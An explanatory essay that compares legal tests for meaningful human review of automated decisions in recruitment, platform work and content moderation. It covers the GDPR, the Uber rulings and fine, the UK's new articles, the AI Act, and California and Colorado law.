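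An early automated step can also rule out a result before any person is involved. A recruiter who reads 200 applications shortlisted by software may be fair, well trained and free to disagree with the software, but can't invite someone whose application it filtered out. Reviewing the recruiter's work would not reveal the problem. Binns and Veale warn that focusing on the final step can distract from the earlier ones, where much of the selection takes place.

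They doubted that courts and regulators could derive clear, fair and consistent rules for many realistic processes. SCHUFA gives some reason for optimism, because the Court looked beyond the person who acted last. But its test works best when a single output largely determines the final decision. It offers less guidance when five tools each have a modest influence and together leave the reviewer little to decide.

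### Uber's drivers and nominal review

Uber drivers tested the meaning of "solely" in the Dutch courts, because the ride-hailing company has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. Several drivers in Britain and Portugal had permanently lost their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber replied that its software only flagged possible fraud, that specialist staff then investigated, and that two of them had to agree before a driver was removed. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this account and held that the decisions were not solely automated.

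The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear the employees' qualifications or knowledge, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before removing them. In a related ruling the same day, the court required Uber to explain some of the automated decisions that affected drivers' work, such as how it allocated rides.

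The appeal ruling applied the idea behind the regulators' guidelines to a company that had named reviewers and a written procedure. It also shows that it matters who has to prove what. The court expected Uber to demonstrate real human involvement, so gaps in the evidence counted against the company. If the drivers had been expected to prove there was none, they would probably have lost, because they could not know what happened in an office in another country.

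A much larger case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French regulator on behalf of Uber drivers there. The regulator worked with its Dutch counterpart, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which led the investigation. In August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. According to its summary in the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, there were 171 French complainants and the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022.

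The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were blocked. The French regulator CNIL, in *Automated decisions* (2026), attributes the finding that the decisions were solely automated to "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions, and it states that Uber has since stopped both violations.

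European regulators can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for such violations. Uber's 2025 turnover was about €44.5 billion, so the maximum would have been roughly €1.78 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, puts the fine at about 46 percent of that maximum. The authority's summary does not split the fine between the automated decisions and the lack of information.

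Uber called the fine disproportionate and strongly disagreed with the decision. The company said that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions, and that it no longer removes drivers permanently through automated systems alone (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*). Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling when the EDPB published the summary in October 2026.

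In the 2023 case, Uber had reviewers, but the court found their role to be little more than symbolic. In the 2026 case, the authority found no human involvement at all in the suspensions and in the removals for low ratings. Even if the fine is upheld on appeal, the case will therefore give little guidance on how much review is enough. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being", but under the regulators' own guidelines that would not be enough unless the person could change the outcome.

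The €825 million fine changes the incentives for companies that saved money by having no reviewers. The cheapest response is to hire reviewers who approve nearly everything, but the Court of Appeal rejected that arrangement. Separate EU rules on platform work also set requirements for human review.

### The proposed change to Article 22

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The package consists of two separate proposals (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The proposal to amend the AI Act became law in July 2026, but the proposal to amend the GDPR is still under negotiation, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

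The Commission wanted to replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a provision that organisations may take such decisions if one of the same three conditions applies. The same decisions might be lawful under either wording. But courts tend to interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and they would have less reason to read a list of permitted cases that way.

The Commission presented its change as a matter of legal certainty. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was abandoning a general ban in order to make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also criticised the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

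A second change, to the contract exception, could matter more in practice. The Commission proposed that a solely automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Under a strict reading of the current rule, an applicant can argue that a bank doesn't need to automate a loan decision because a clerk could make it. That argument would fail under the new text. Since a clerk could make almost any loan decision, the amendment would open the exception to many more lenders.

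It would also weaken the incentive to add a person beforehand. A lender could let software decide and provide a human only for applicants who object. Some of the reviewers this would remove probably accept the software's output without checking it, and their applicants would gain a formal right to contest the result. Other applicants would lose a careful reading of their file and have to ask for one after a refusal. Which group is larger depends on how carefully reviewers work today.

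National governments negotiate their side of the legislation in the Council of the EU. An early Council draft appeared to drop the Commission's restructuring of Article 22, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). According to the explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the next draft, from April 2026, kept the prohibition with limited exemptions but clarified in the preamble that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if software is not the only way to take it. A draft that the Council of the EU (2026) discussed in May kept this clarification and added that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive. Because this rule compares only automated methods, it would not oblige a lender to have a person decide instead.

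The governments thus seemed to side with the critics on the form of the rule and with the Commission on the contract exception. They agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). News coverage concentrated on other parts of the package. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, for example, covers the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, but not Article 22. The spring drafts show the direction of the talks, but the final wording may differ.

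The European Parliament has yet to settle its position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects it to do in February 2027. Parliament, Council and Commission can negotiate a common text only after that. In its *Ranking*, the Austrian privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 of the amendments that members of Parliament had proposed on data protection and online privacy. The United Kingdom has already replaced its version of Article 22 with rules that permit most fully automated decisions, subject to safeguards.

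### Recruitment in 2027

While legislators negotiate, regulators are preparing to enforce the current rule in recruitment. Each year the EDPB picks a topic for national authorities to investigate together, and authorities join voluntarily. In November 2026 it announced that its sixth such action, which will begin during 2027, would concern automated decision-making in recruitment, including decisions by AI. The authorities will look at tools that screen candidates, focusing on the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access to information.

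Article 22 is hard to apply to recruitment because employers rarely admit to automating decisions. They describe their software as decision support, and a recruiter is usually involved somewhere in the process. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, written by a compliance platform for employers, notes that screening, scoring and ranking may happen in separate systems, so an employer that examines one tool at a time can miss their combined effect. A tool that hides low-ranked candidates from the recruiter's default view can determine the outcome without issuing a rejection.

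Binns and Veale described these difficulties, and the action may produce the first systematic evidence of how common they are. That will depend largely on whether the authorities ask for records of how many applications a recruiter opened and how often someone the software had ranked low got an interview.

The right of access matters because someone who doesn't know that software made a decision has no reason to ask for a human to reconsider it. A rejected job candidate, for example, usually gets a short, polite email and has no idea whether a person or a program read the application.

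## What must a human reviewer be able to do for the review to count?

Suppose a recruiter opens a job application, sees that software has scored the candidate 42 out of 100, and rejects the candidate 20 seconds later. The recruiter was free to read the CV and invite the candidate anyway, but did neither. A person made this decision in the ordinary sense, but whether their involvement counts legally depends on where and when it happens, because the UK, the EU, California and Colorado have different tests.

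In the UK and under California's privacy rules, a decision with enough human involvement falls outside the rules on automated decisions, much as it does under Article 22 of the GDPR. But under the EU's AI Act, an employer that uses high-risk software must arrange human oversight however much work its recruiters put into each case.

### Meaningful involvement in the UK

Parliament replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026. Article 22A sets the test of meaningful human involvement. Its only guidance on what "meaningful" means is that anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as someone's likely performance at work.

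British organisations may now let software alone make most decisions that significantly affect people. Article 22B keeps tight limits on such decisions when they use sensitive data. Whenever software alone makes a significant decision, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell the person affected about it and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. In most cases, the test of meaningful involvement now determines only whether the person gets these safeguards, not whether the decision is lawful.

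Article 22D allows ministers, with Parliament's approval, to specify when human involvement counts as meaningful. They could rule out confirming a score without opening the file, or decide that a particular kind of brief check is enough.

In AI guidance that predates the new articles, the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expected reviewers to weigh and interpret the software's recommendation, consider all the available input data along with other factors, and have the authority and competence to disagree. It warned that if reviewers routinely agree with the software and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated.

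In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, which rejected the idea that having a human in the loop is enough by itself. According to Crick's summary of the report in *Human rights in the loop* (2026), a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the software's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs real permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

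The committee's report doesn't change the law, but its emphasis on independence makes the test harder to meet. A reviewer who has training, authority and the complete file can still lack independence if they start from the algorithm's output.

### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system, including software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. It divides responsibility for that oversight between the provider, which builds the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

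Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override that output or stop the system. The design must also let them stay aware of the risk of automation bias, which the article explicitly mentions. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, the article requires, with some exceptions, that two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

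Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when it uses such a system to make or help make decisions about them.

These duties do not apply yet. The July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, such as medical devices, that fall under EU safety rules.

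Both articles concern what an overseer is able to do. Neither sets a minimum review time per case or requires anyone to reconsider each result, so an employer could comply even if some of its recruiters follow the score without thinking. A supervisor who monitors the system's results across thousands of applications could be the overseer instead of the recruiter, which fits Baum and Laux's distinction between making decisions and overseeing them.

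### People who already have the job

The EU's Platform Work Directive sets stricter requirements but covers only people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, whether or not they are legally employees. National governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law.

Under the directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other decision that harms the worker as much. A platform can't let software close an account and offer human review only afterwards, so the rule would forbid the automatic suspensions for which the Dutch authority fined Uber.

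Platforms must also employ enough people with the competence, training and authority to oversee their systems and override automated decisions. The directive protects these people from being dismissed or disciplined for doing their job. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act contain no such protection, even though someone with formal authority to override the software may hesitate to do so if managers resent the delay.

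Workers can also demand an explanation of any decision made or supported by software. For the most serious decisions, such as closing an account, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must answer in writing within two weeks.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must first corroborate its output with supporting information, such as personnel records, work samples or witness interviews. Employers can't use an output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

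Corroboration is a more specific task than oversight. Even a manager who fully understands the software and has full authority to ignore it can't dismiss someone primarily on its output unless other material supports it. If the software calculates that a warehouse worker is slow, and the manager's written evaluation quotes the same productivity figures, the evaluation adds no independent evidence. SmarterArticles asks what makes a decision human when the reviewer checks the software's output against figures the software produced.

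An employer might also argue that it did not rely "primarily" on the software because a manager considered other things too. Workers would find this hard to dispute because of how the bill handles notice. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2025 over its notice requirements, and SB 947 requires employers to notify workers only after disciplining or dismissing them, and only if they relied primarily on the software to do so. An employer that wrongly denies primary reliance therefore sends no notice, and the worker may never learn that software was involved.

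### Different thresholds in California and Colorado

California's privacy agency has issued separate rules on automated decisions, which take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover hiring, but only by businesses that meet certain thresholds, such as processing the personal information of 100,000 or more people or households a year. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares them with Colorado's new law, which takes effect on the same day and has no size threshold.

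The California rules apply only when software substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the software's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a human reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, weigh it alongside everything else relevant to the case, and be able to make or change the decision based on that assessment. If any of these is missing, the rules apply.

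Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when a software output "materially influences" an important decision about someone, for instance in employment, housing or lending. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the law has no general exclusion for decisions that a human reviews. A conscientious review could therefore exempt a decision from California's rules but not from Colorado's, if the reviewer gives the software's score some weight.

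Influence is hard to prove because it happens partly in the decision-maker's head. Colorado's attorney general addressed this in rules adopted on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes Rule 6.2. The rule presumes material influence if the software produces a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision.

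The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. Relevant evidence includes whether that person independently reviewed substantial information besides the software's output, had the time, authority and expertise to do so, and made decisions that departed from the output. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at their scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager simply hires the first name on a ranked list.

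Business groups dislike the presumption. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that an October draft went beyond the statute in several places and urges the state to narrow the presumption. The objection has some merit, because a recruiter can see a score without being influenced by it. But only the employer knows what its recruiter read, so a rule that required candidates to prove influence would rarely apply. A recruiter who studied the file can usually leave some record of having done so.

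Colorado's law sets a second test that applies after a rejection or another adverse outcome. The person affected can ask for "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have the authority to change the decision. They must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available and must not default to the software's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind it, but does not need the source code. Developers must supply instructions for this review.

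The phrase "commercially reasonable" could weaken the right where people need it most. An employer that rejected 50 candidates can easily review the few who ask, but one that rejected 50,000 with the help of software might argue that it can't afford to, even though an error in the software would have harmed far more people.

The law also excludes content moderation and various technologies for preventing fraud, so a Colorado version of the Universal Credit advances model might be exempt. Tools that only summarise or organise information for a human are excluded too, unless they produce a score, recommendation or other inference that influences the result. An employer could therefore replace the number 42 with a paragraph about the candidate's career. If the paragraph called the candidate a poor fit, it would probably count as an inference, but if it merely left out the candidate's best project,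 it might not.

### Informed or independent?

These tests require a reviewer to know about the software's output, but the Joint Committee also wants the reviewer's view to be independent of it. These demands are difficult to combine because understanding a score of 42 means looking at it and learning what it is based on, so the reviewer has that number in mind before reading the CV.

DWP put independence first when it hid the fraud score from the caseworkers who review benefit advances. They are well placed to form their own view, but they would struggle to meet California's three-part test, which requires the reviewer to interpret and analyse the output. They also could not carry out a meaningful human review in Colorado, because that requires information about the output that DWP withholds.

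An employer could satisfy both demands by having the recruiter read the application and record a provisional decision before seeing the score and the reasons for it. If the provisional decision and the score disagreed, the recruiter would look at the application again. Colorado's presumption would still apply, because the recruiter would see the score before making the final decision, but the provisional decision would be good evidence of an independent review.

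If recruiters have to read every application before seeing its score, though, the score saves them little time. An employer could use this procedure for a random sample of applications to check whether its recruiters depend on the score for the rest, but the candidates outside the sample would still get the ordinary, faster treatment.

### The tests side by side

| Law | What triggers it | When the human must act | What the human needs | Who must prove it |
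|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Before, to avoid the safeguards; otherwise afterwards, on request | Authority, competence and all available input data, according to the ICO | The organisation, which has a general duty to demonstrate compliance |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use of a high-risk system | While the system is in use | Competence, training, authority and support; the ability to interpret and override the output | The provider documents the design and the deployer keeps logs |
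| Platform Work Directive | Automated systems that significantly affect platform workers | Before a suspension or similar decision; again if the worker asks for a review | Competence, training, authority to override and protection from reprisals | The platform gives written reasons, and courts can order it to disclose evidence |
| California SB 947 | Reliance on software to discipline or dismiss | Before | Supporting information that corroborates the output | The employer tells the worker that a human corroborated it; public authorities enforce the law |
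| California privacy rules | Software that substantially replaces human decision-making | Before, to stay outside the rules; otherwise sometimes afterwards, on appeal | The ability to interpret the output, other relevant information and authority to change the decision | No presumption like Colorado's; the business needs evidence if it claims human involvement |
| Colorado SB26-189 | An output that materially influences an important decision | Before, to rebut the presumption; afterwards, on request | Before: time, authority, expertise and other substantial information. Afterwards: also training, primary evidence and information about the output | The employer, if the decision-maker saw the output |

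### Twenty seconds and a score of 42

The 20-second rejection would probably be solely automated in the UK, because the recruiter considered only the score, which is a form of profiling. A job refusal is also significant enough for Article 22C to apply. The rejection could still be lawful if the software used no sensitive data, but the employer would have to tell the candidate about the automated decision and have someone reconsider it on request. If the recruiter had spent five minutes on the CV and genuinely weighed it against the score, the candidate would not have these rights under Article 22C.

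The time a recruiter spends matters only as evidence of what they contributed to the decision. If the job is for a registered nurse and the recruiter notices that the candidate has no registration, ten seconds are enough to reject the application for a sound reason that doesn't depend on the score. A recruiter who spends ten minutes looking for reasons to justify a score of 42 may contribute less.

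In an EU country, the AI Act will apply to the scoring software from 2 December 2027. An investigator would ask the provider whether a recruiter could find out what a score of 42 means. The score might rank the candidate against others, predict job performance or measure how closely the CV matches the advertisement. The investigator would also ask the employer whom it had assigned to oversee the tool, and what training and authority that person had.

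One hasty rejection wouldn't necessarily violate either article. But if recruiters rejected every low-scoring candidate within seconds, it would be hard to believe anyone was overseeing the system effectively. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to the rejection.

Neither the Platform Work Directive's human review nor SB 947 would help this candidate. The directive doesn't cover ordinary employers. A delivery platform choosing couriers has to give applicants some information about its automated systems, but the rights to a human decision and a review protect only people who already work through the platform. SB 947 covers discipline and dismissal, so it doesn't apply to hiring. If 42 were the performance score of a Californian employee, a manager who relied mainly on it would have to find corroborating evidence before dismissing the employee, and could hardly do that in 20 seconds.

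California's privacy rules cover hiring. The recruiter had the authority to decide and perhaps knew how to read the score, but did not analyse any other relevant information. The decision therefore lacks human involvement under the rules, and a covered business would have to notify the candidate before using the software and provide access to information about the decision afterwards.

The candidate might still get no human review. Businesses normally have to let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Zweifel-Keegan explains that this duty doesn't apply to software used in hiring decisions solely to assess someone's ability to do the job, provided it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. If the scoring tool qualifies, the candidate can find out how it reached 42 but has no right under these rules to have a person review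 the CV.

In Colorado, Rule 6.2 would presume that the score influenced the rejection, and the employer would have nothing to rebut that with. The employer would have 30 days to explain the software's role to the candidate. Staney reports that if the candidate then asked for a human review, the employer would have ten days to confirm the request and 45 days to finish the review without using AI. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of the rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), also required employers to disclose a score that was a principal reason for the result and to describe the role of any human reviewers.

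Under that draft, an employer writing honestly to the candidate would have had to say that a recruiter saw a score of 42 and looked at nothing else. Few employers would want to send that letter, so requiring them to describe the review may improve reviews as much as testing whether the review was good enough.

Under Colorado's law, the candidate could ask the employer to correct factual errors, such as a wrong employment date, but not the score, because the right to correction excludes scores, predictions and opinions. If the software had treated two years spent caring for a parent as a lack of commitment, the dates would be accurate, so only the human review could help.

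All this is still uncertain in practice. The AI company xAI has challenged Colorado's law in court, and a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge's decision. According to Staney, the rules had been adopted but were not yet final in early December 2026.

### Can an employer meet these tests on paper?

One objection is that employers can meet most of these requirements without improving a single decision. An employer can write the authority to reject the score into the recruiter's job description, certify the recruiter as competent after an hour of online training, and provide the required information through a link to the developer's manual, while the recruiter continues to reject candidates in 20 seconds.

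A supervisor's authority to override an automated decision doesn't show whether anyone reviewed it carefully, or at all. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system generated warnings and dismissals over productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon replied that supervisors could override the process. About 300 full-time workers at the Baltimore warehouse lost their jobs for inefficiency in just over a year. SmarterArticles, which recounts the case, observes that the important question was whether anyone did intervene, and on what basis.

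The AI Act is particularly open to this objection because it concentrates on the overseer's abilities. McClune (2026) complains in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that nobody specifies exactly how companies should provide the required oversight or who should do it. Some vagueness is unavoidable in a law that covers both exam marking and border control, but it lets a company choose the interpretation that costs it least.

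Employers can record what reviewers do. Recruitment software can log when a recruiter opened the CV, how long it stayed open, what the recruiter decided and whether the decision matched the score. Colorado's list of evidence gives employers a reason to keep such records. In October 2026 Kerry Thornhill, a master's student, asked the state to go further. Thornhill's comment, published as Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, proposes records of what human reviewers considered. Staney, who has 20 years in recruiting, says recruiters tracked speed but never how they reached a decision, and can't remember anyone asking them to show it.

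Logs can provide good evidence that a review was not meaningful. Suppose an employer's records show that recruiters rejected 498 of the 500 candidates who scored below 50, taking a median of 20 seconds per rejection, and opened only 12 CVs. The employer could not plausibly claim that its recruiters had considered each person, whatever authority their job descriptions gave them.

A log of viewing times and overrides can look good even when the review was careless. A CV can stay open for three minutes while the recruiter answers emails. A recruiter who agrees with 498 of 500 scores may be deferring to the software, or the software may usually be right. If regulators treated a low override rate as suspicious, managers could ask for 25 overrides in every 500 cases, and recruiters could meet that target by letting through borderline candidates at random.

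Written reasons are harder to fake if they mention details found only in the file, but a language model can now produce such reasons in seconds. Colorado's ban on AI assistance in the later review therefore has a practical purpose, though it may be hard to enforce. McClune cites a report that OpenAI had dismissed several contractors hired to grade its model's answers because they used AI to do it.

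Recording recruiters' every click is also intrusive. A log of how long each CV stayed open is similar to the Amazon system's tracking of how long workers' scanners sat idle. Employers could reduce the intrusion by keeping detailed records for only a sample of cases, or by using the records to judge the process as a whole and never an individual recruiter's speed.

A reviewer's authority is perhaps the hardest thing to prove from a log. A recruiter may be free to override the score but know that every override leads to an awkward meeting. Crick argues that control belongs to the whole organisation around the reviewer, including its rules and the time it allows, so an override button provides little assurance if managers discourage people from using it. Records of what happened to reviewers who disagreed with the software would be better evidence than a statement of their powers.

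Even good records are of little use if nobody examines them. Candidates in the UK and the EU can complain to a data protection regulator or go to court, and in the Uber case the Amsterdam Court of Appeal counted the gaps in the company's evidence against it. In Colorado only the attorney general can enforce the new law, so rejected candidates can't sue under it. The attorney general usually gives the company 60 days to correct the problem first. The Department of Law told businesses in October that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw found too vague to plan around.

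California's SB 947 also leaves enforcement to public authorities, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. Suppose corroborating one dismissal takes a manager two hours and costs the employer $100. If officials penalise fewer than one in five violations, skipping the review is cheaper on average, leaving aside other lawsuits and damage to the employer's reputation.

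## How do people and software share the work of online moderation?

Content moderation is a platform's work of detecting and acting on posts or accounts that break the law or its rules. A large social network can't have people check every post, the way an employer could pay a recruiter to open every application. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Facebook and Instagram users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content in three months, and the company removed less than 1 percent of it for breaking its rules. Software examines nearly all of this content, and the platform's designers decide which posts reach a human reviewer.

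### From upload to appeal

Moderation starts when software flags a post or a user reports one. The simplest programs search for listed words or compare a picture with copies of known illegal images. A classifier, a model trained on earlier posts and moderators' decisions about them, estimates the probability that a new post breaks a particular rule.

The platform then needs thresholds. Suppose, for illustration, that it removes every post that scores 0.95 or more, sends posts between 0.60 and 0.95 to moderators, and leaves the rest alone. If the probabilities are accurate, at most one in 20 automatic removals is a mistake. Lowering the upper threshold to 0.90 would shorten the moderators' queue, but as many as one in ten automatic removals could then be wrong. Moderators get only the uncertain cases, so they don't see a harmless post that the software removed unless its author complains.

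Moderators usually can't clear the whole queue, so software ranks the posts in it. In its first transparency reports under EU platform law, in 2023, Meta listed severity, virality and the likelihood of a violation among the factors it uses for ranking. A post with a 90 percent chance of breaking the rules and 100 expected viewers would produce 90 harmful views on average. One with a 60 percent chance and a million expected viewers would produce 600,000, so it makes sense to review the less suspicious post first.

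Reviewers may never reach posts at the bottom of the queue. Meta once removed a news report about the Taliban. It had a separate queue for finding wrongful removals, but fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers worked on it. The Oversight Board found that the post had low priority in that queue and nobody reviewed it there. The Board is a group of outside experts that Meta set up to review a small selection of its moderation decisions, and its rulings on individual posts bind the company.

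Moderators' decisions also train the software. A moderator who finds a violation labels the post with the rule it broke, and the label becomes training data for the next version of the classifier. The label doesn't explain the decision. In the Taliban case, Meta told the Oversight Board that it couldn't say why two reviewers had wrongly found a violation, because moderators don't have to record reasons beyond classifying the violation. The Board suspected that the rules were unclear to moderators. A classifier trained on such labels may make the same mistakes.

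Finally, the author can appeal. A person at the platform or another program reviews the post again, and a few cases go on to the Oversight Board.

### A speech in parliament

One post from Pakistan passed through most of these stages. On 16 May 2023, a few days after the arrest of the former prime minister Imran Khan, a small Urdu-language news outlet posted a video on Facebook of a politician addressing parliament. The politician said that conditions would not improve until "50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges, 50 bureaucrats are hanged", according to the translation in Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024). He compared the hangings to a legend in which ancient Egyptians sacrificed people to stop the Nile from flooding, and counted himself among the guilty.

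According to the Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), Meta's software flagged the post as a possible violation 45 times between June and September and generated reports for review. Ordinary moderators reviewed two of the reports. One moderator found no violation, and the other decided the post broke the rule against violence and incitement.

For most accounts, that second decision would presumably have been enough to remove the video. But the outlet was in Meta's cross-check programme, which gives selected accounts an extra review, so the post stayed up until that review. Policy and subject specialists then concluded that it broke no rule. Meta thought the outlet was informing people about the speech and that the talk of hangings was political hyperbole. It still referred the case to the Board as a difficult one, and in April 2024 the Board agreed that the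 post should stay up.

If the same software was reacting to the same words each time, the 45 flags provided little more evidence than one would have. The moderators gave two different answers, and nothing in the answers alone showed which was right. Knowledge of Pakistani politics and of an exception for posts that raise awareness of a threat settled the matter. At the time, that exception appeared only in Meta's internal guidance, so the outlet could not have cited it.

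The Board accepted the case in January 2024 but did not decide it until April, two months after Pakistan voted. Its decision stressed the importance of such speech before an election. The delay did little damage because the video was online throughout. In another Pakistani case, about a documentary on child abuse, Meta took 18 months to make a final decision, and the Oversight Board noted with alarm that the video had been viewed 21.8 million times by then.

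### Where EU law requires a person

EU law asks for a person mainly at the end of the process. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's general law on online platforms, allows software to make the first decision about any post. It attaches duties of disclosure instead:

- Under Article 14, a platform's terms must explain how it moderates, including its use of algorithms and human review. It must enforce those terms diligently, objectively and proportionately.
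- Under Article 15, it must report publicly on its moderation, with indicators of how accurate its automated tools are and how often they may err.
- Under Article 16, it must let people report illegal content, decide on their reports in a timely and non-arbitrary way, and tell them if it used software to decide.
- Under Article 17, it must give the author of a restricted post specific reasons, and state whether software found the post or helped to decide about it.

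If a platform removed a French newspaper's video, the newspaper would therefore learn which rule the platform had applied and whether a program had applied it, but it would not yet be entitled to a human decision.

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users at least six months to contest a moderation decision free of charge, and someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Under Article 20(6), platforms must handle complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified people and may not leave the decision to software alone. Small companies are generally exempt. In Baum and Laux's terms, the DSA makes the person a switch, because an automatic removal stands unless somebody objects.

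"Supervision" might mean that a qualified person considers each complaint, or it might allow software to propose an answer to every complaint while a few experts monitor the results. Some legal scholars prefer a version of the second approach to a large workforce that decides complaints one by one. But a platform whose staff approved every proposed answer without reading it would have trouble showing that its decisions were not solely automated.

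Two older laws go further for particular kinds of content. The Copyright Directive of 2019 makes large sharing platforms liable for users' uploads unless they obtain licences or make serious efforts to block unlicensed works. This encourages platforms to use filters, which can recognise a song but can't easily tell whether someone is parodying it. Under Article 17(9), decisions to block or remove uploads therefore "shall be subject to human review". The Court of Justice treated this requirement as part of the complaint procedure that protects users whose lawful uploads a platform has blocked, although the wording could cover every removal.

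Under the terrorist content regulation of 2021, a platform normally has one hour to remove terrorist content after an authority orders it to, which gives it a reason to automate. But if it uses technical tools to keep such content off its service, Article 5(3) requires safeguards, "in particular through human oversight and verification", so that it doesn't remove lawful material. This duty applies even before anyone complains, though the regulation doesn't explicitly require a person to check each match.

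The European Media Freedom Act gives news organisations additional protection. Before a very large platform suspends a recognised media service or restricts the visibility of its posts for breaking the platform's terms, it must normally send its reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply. This gives a person time to review the decision, although the act doesn't mention human reviewers.

| Rule | When it applies | What it requires |
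|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 14 to 17 | At the first decision and in public reports | Disclosure and reasons, but no human decision |
| DSA, Article 20(6) | When a user complains | Supervision by qualified staff, and more than automated means |
| Copyright Directive, Article 17(9) | When a user contests the blocking of an upload | Human review |
| Terrorist content regulation, Article 5(3) | While a platform uses technical tools against such content | Human oversight and verification |
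| Media Freedom Act, Article 18 | Before a very large platform restricts a recognised media service | Reasons and a chance to reply |

### Article 22 and the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR may also apply. A post linked to an account is personal data, and removing it arguably has a legal effect because it changes what the author gets under the contract with the platform. The argument is stronger when a platform closes the account of someone who earns a living through it, as the Uber drivers did.

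If Article 22 does apply, the platform needs one of its exceptions. The most convenient one covers decisions that EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. On this view, the DSA authorises automated removals, and its duty to give reasons and its complaint procedure are the safeguards. But the DSA never expressly authorises these removals. It assumes that platforms make them and regulates how. Posts also reveal people's religion, politics and health, and Article 22 is stricter about such data. Still, courts seem unlikely to read Article 22 as giving every author a human reviewer before removal, because that would defeat the automation that the DSA plainly permits.

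Article 14 of the AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk uses of AI, such as filtering job applications. Content moderation is not on the high-risk list, even when it affects millions of people, so the requirement doesn't cover it. The European Parliament tried to add the largest platforms' recommender systems, which choose the posts people see, but the final text left them out. The act's preamble instead refers AI inside very large platforms to the DSA, which already requires those companies to assess and reduce the risks of their algorithms and moderation. The Commission can still extend the high-risk list.

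### How much does software decide alone?

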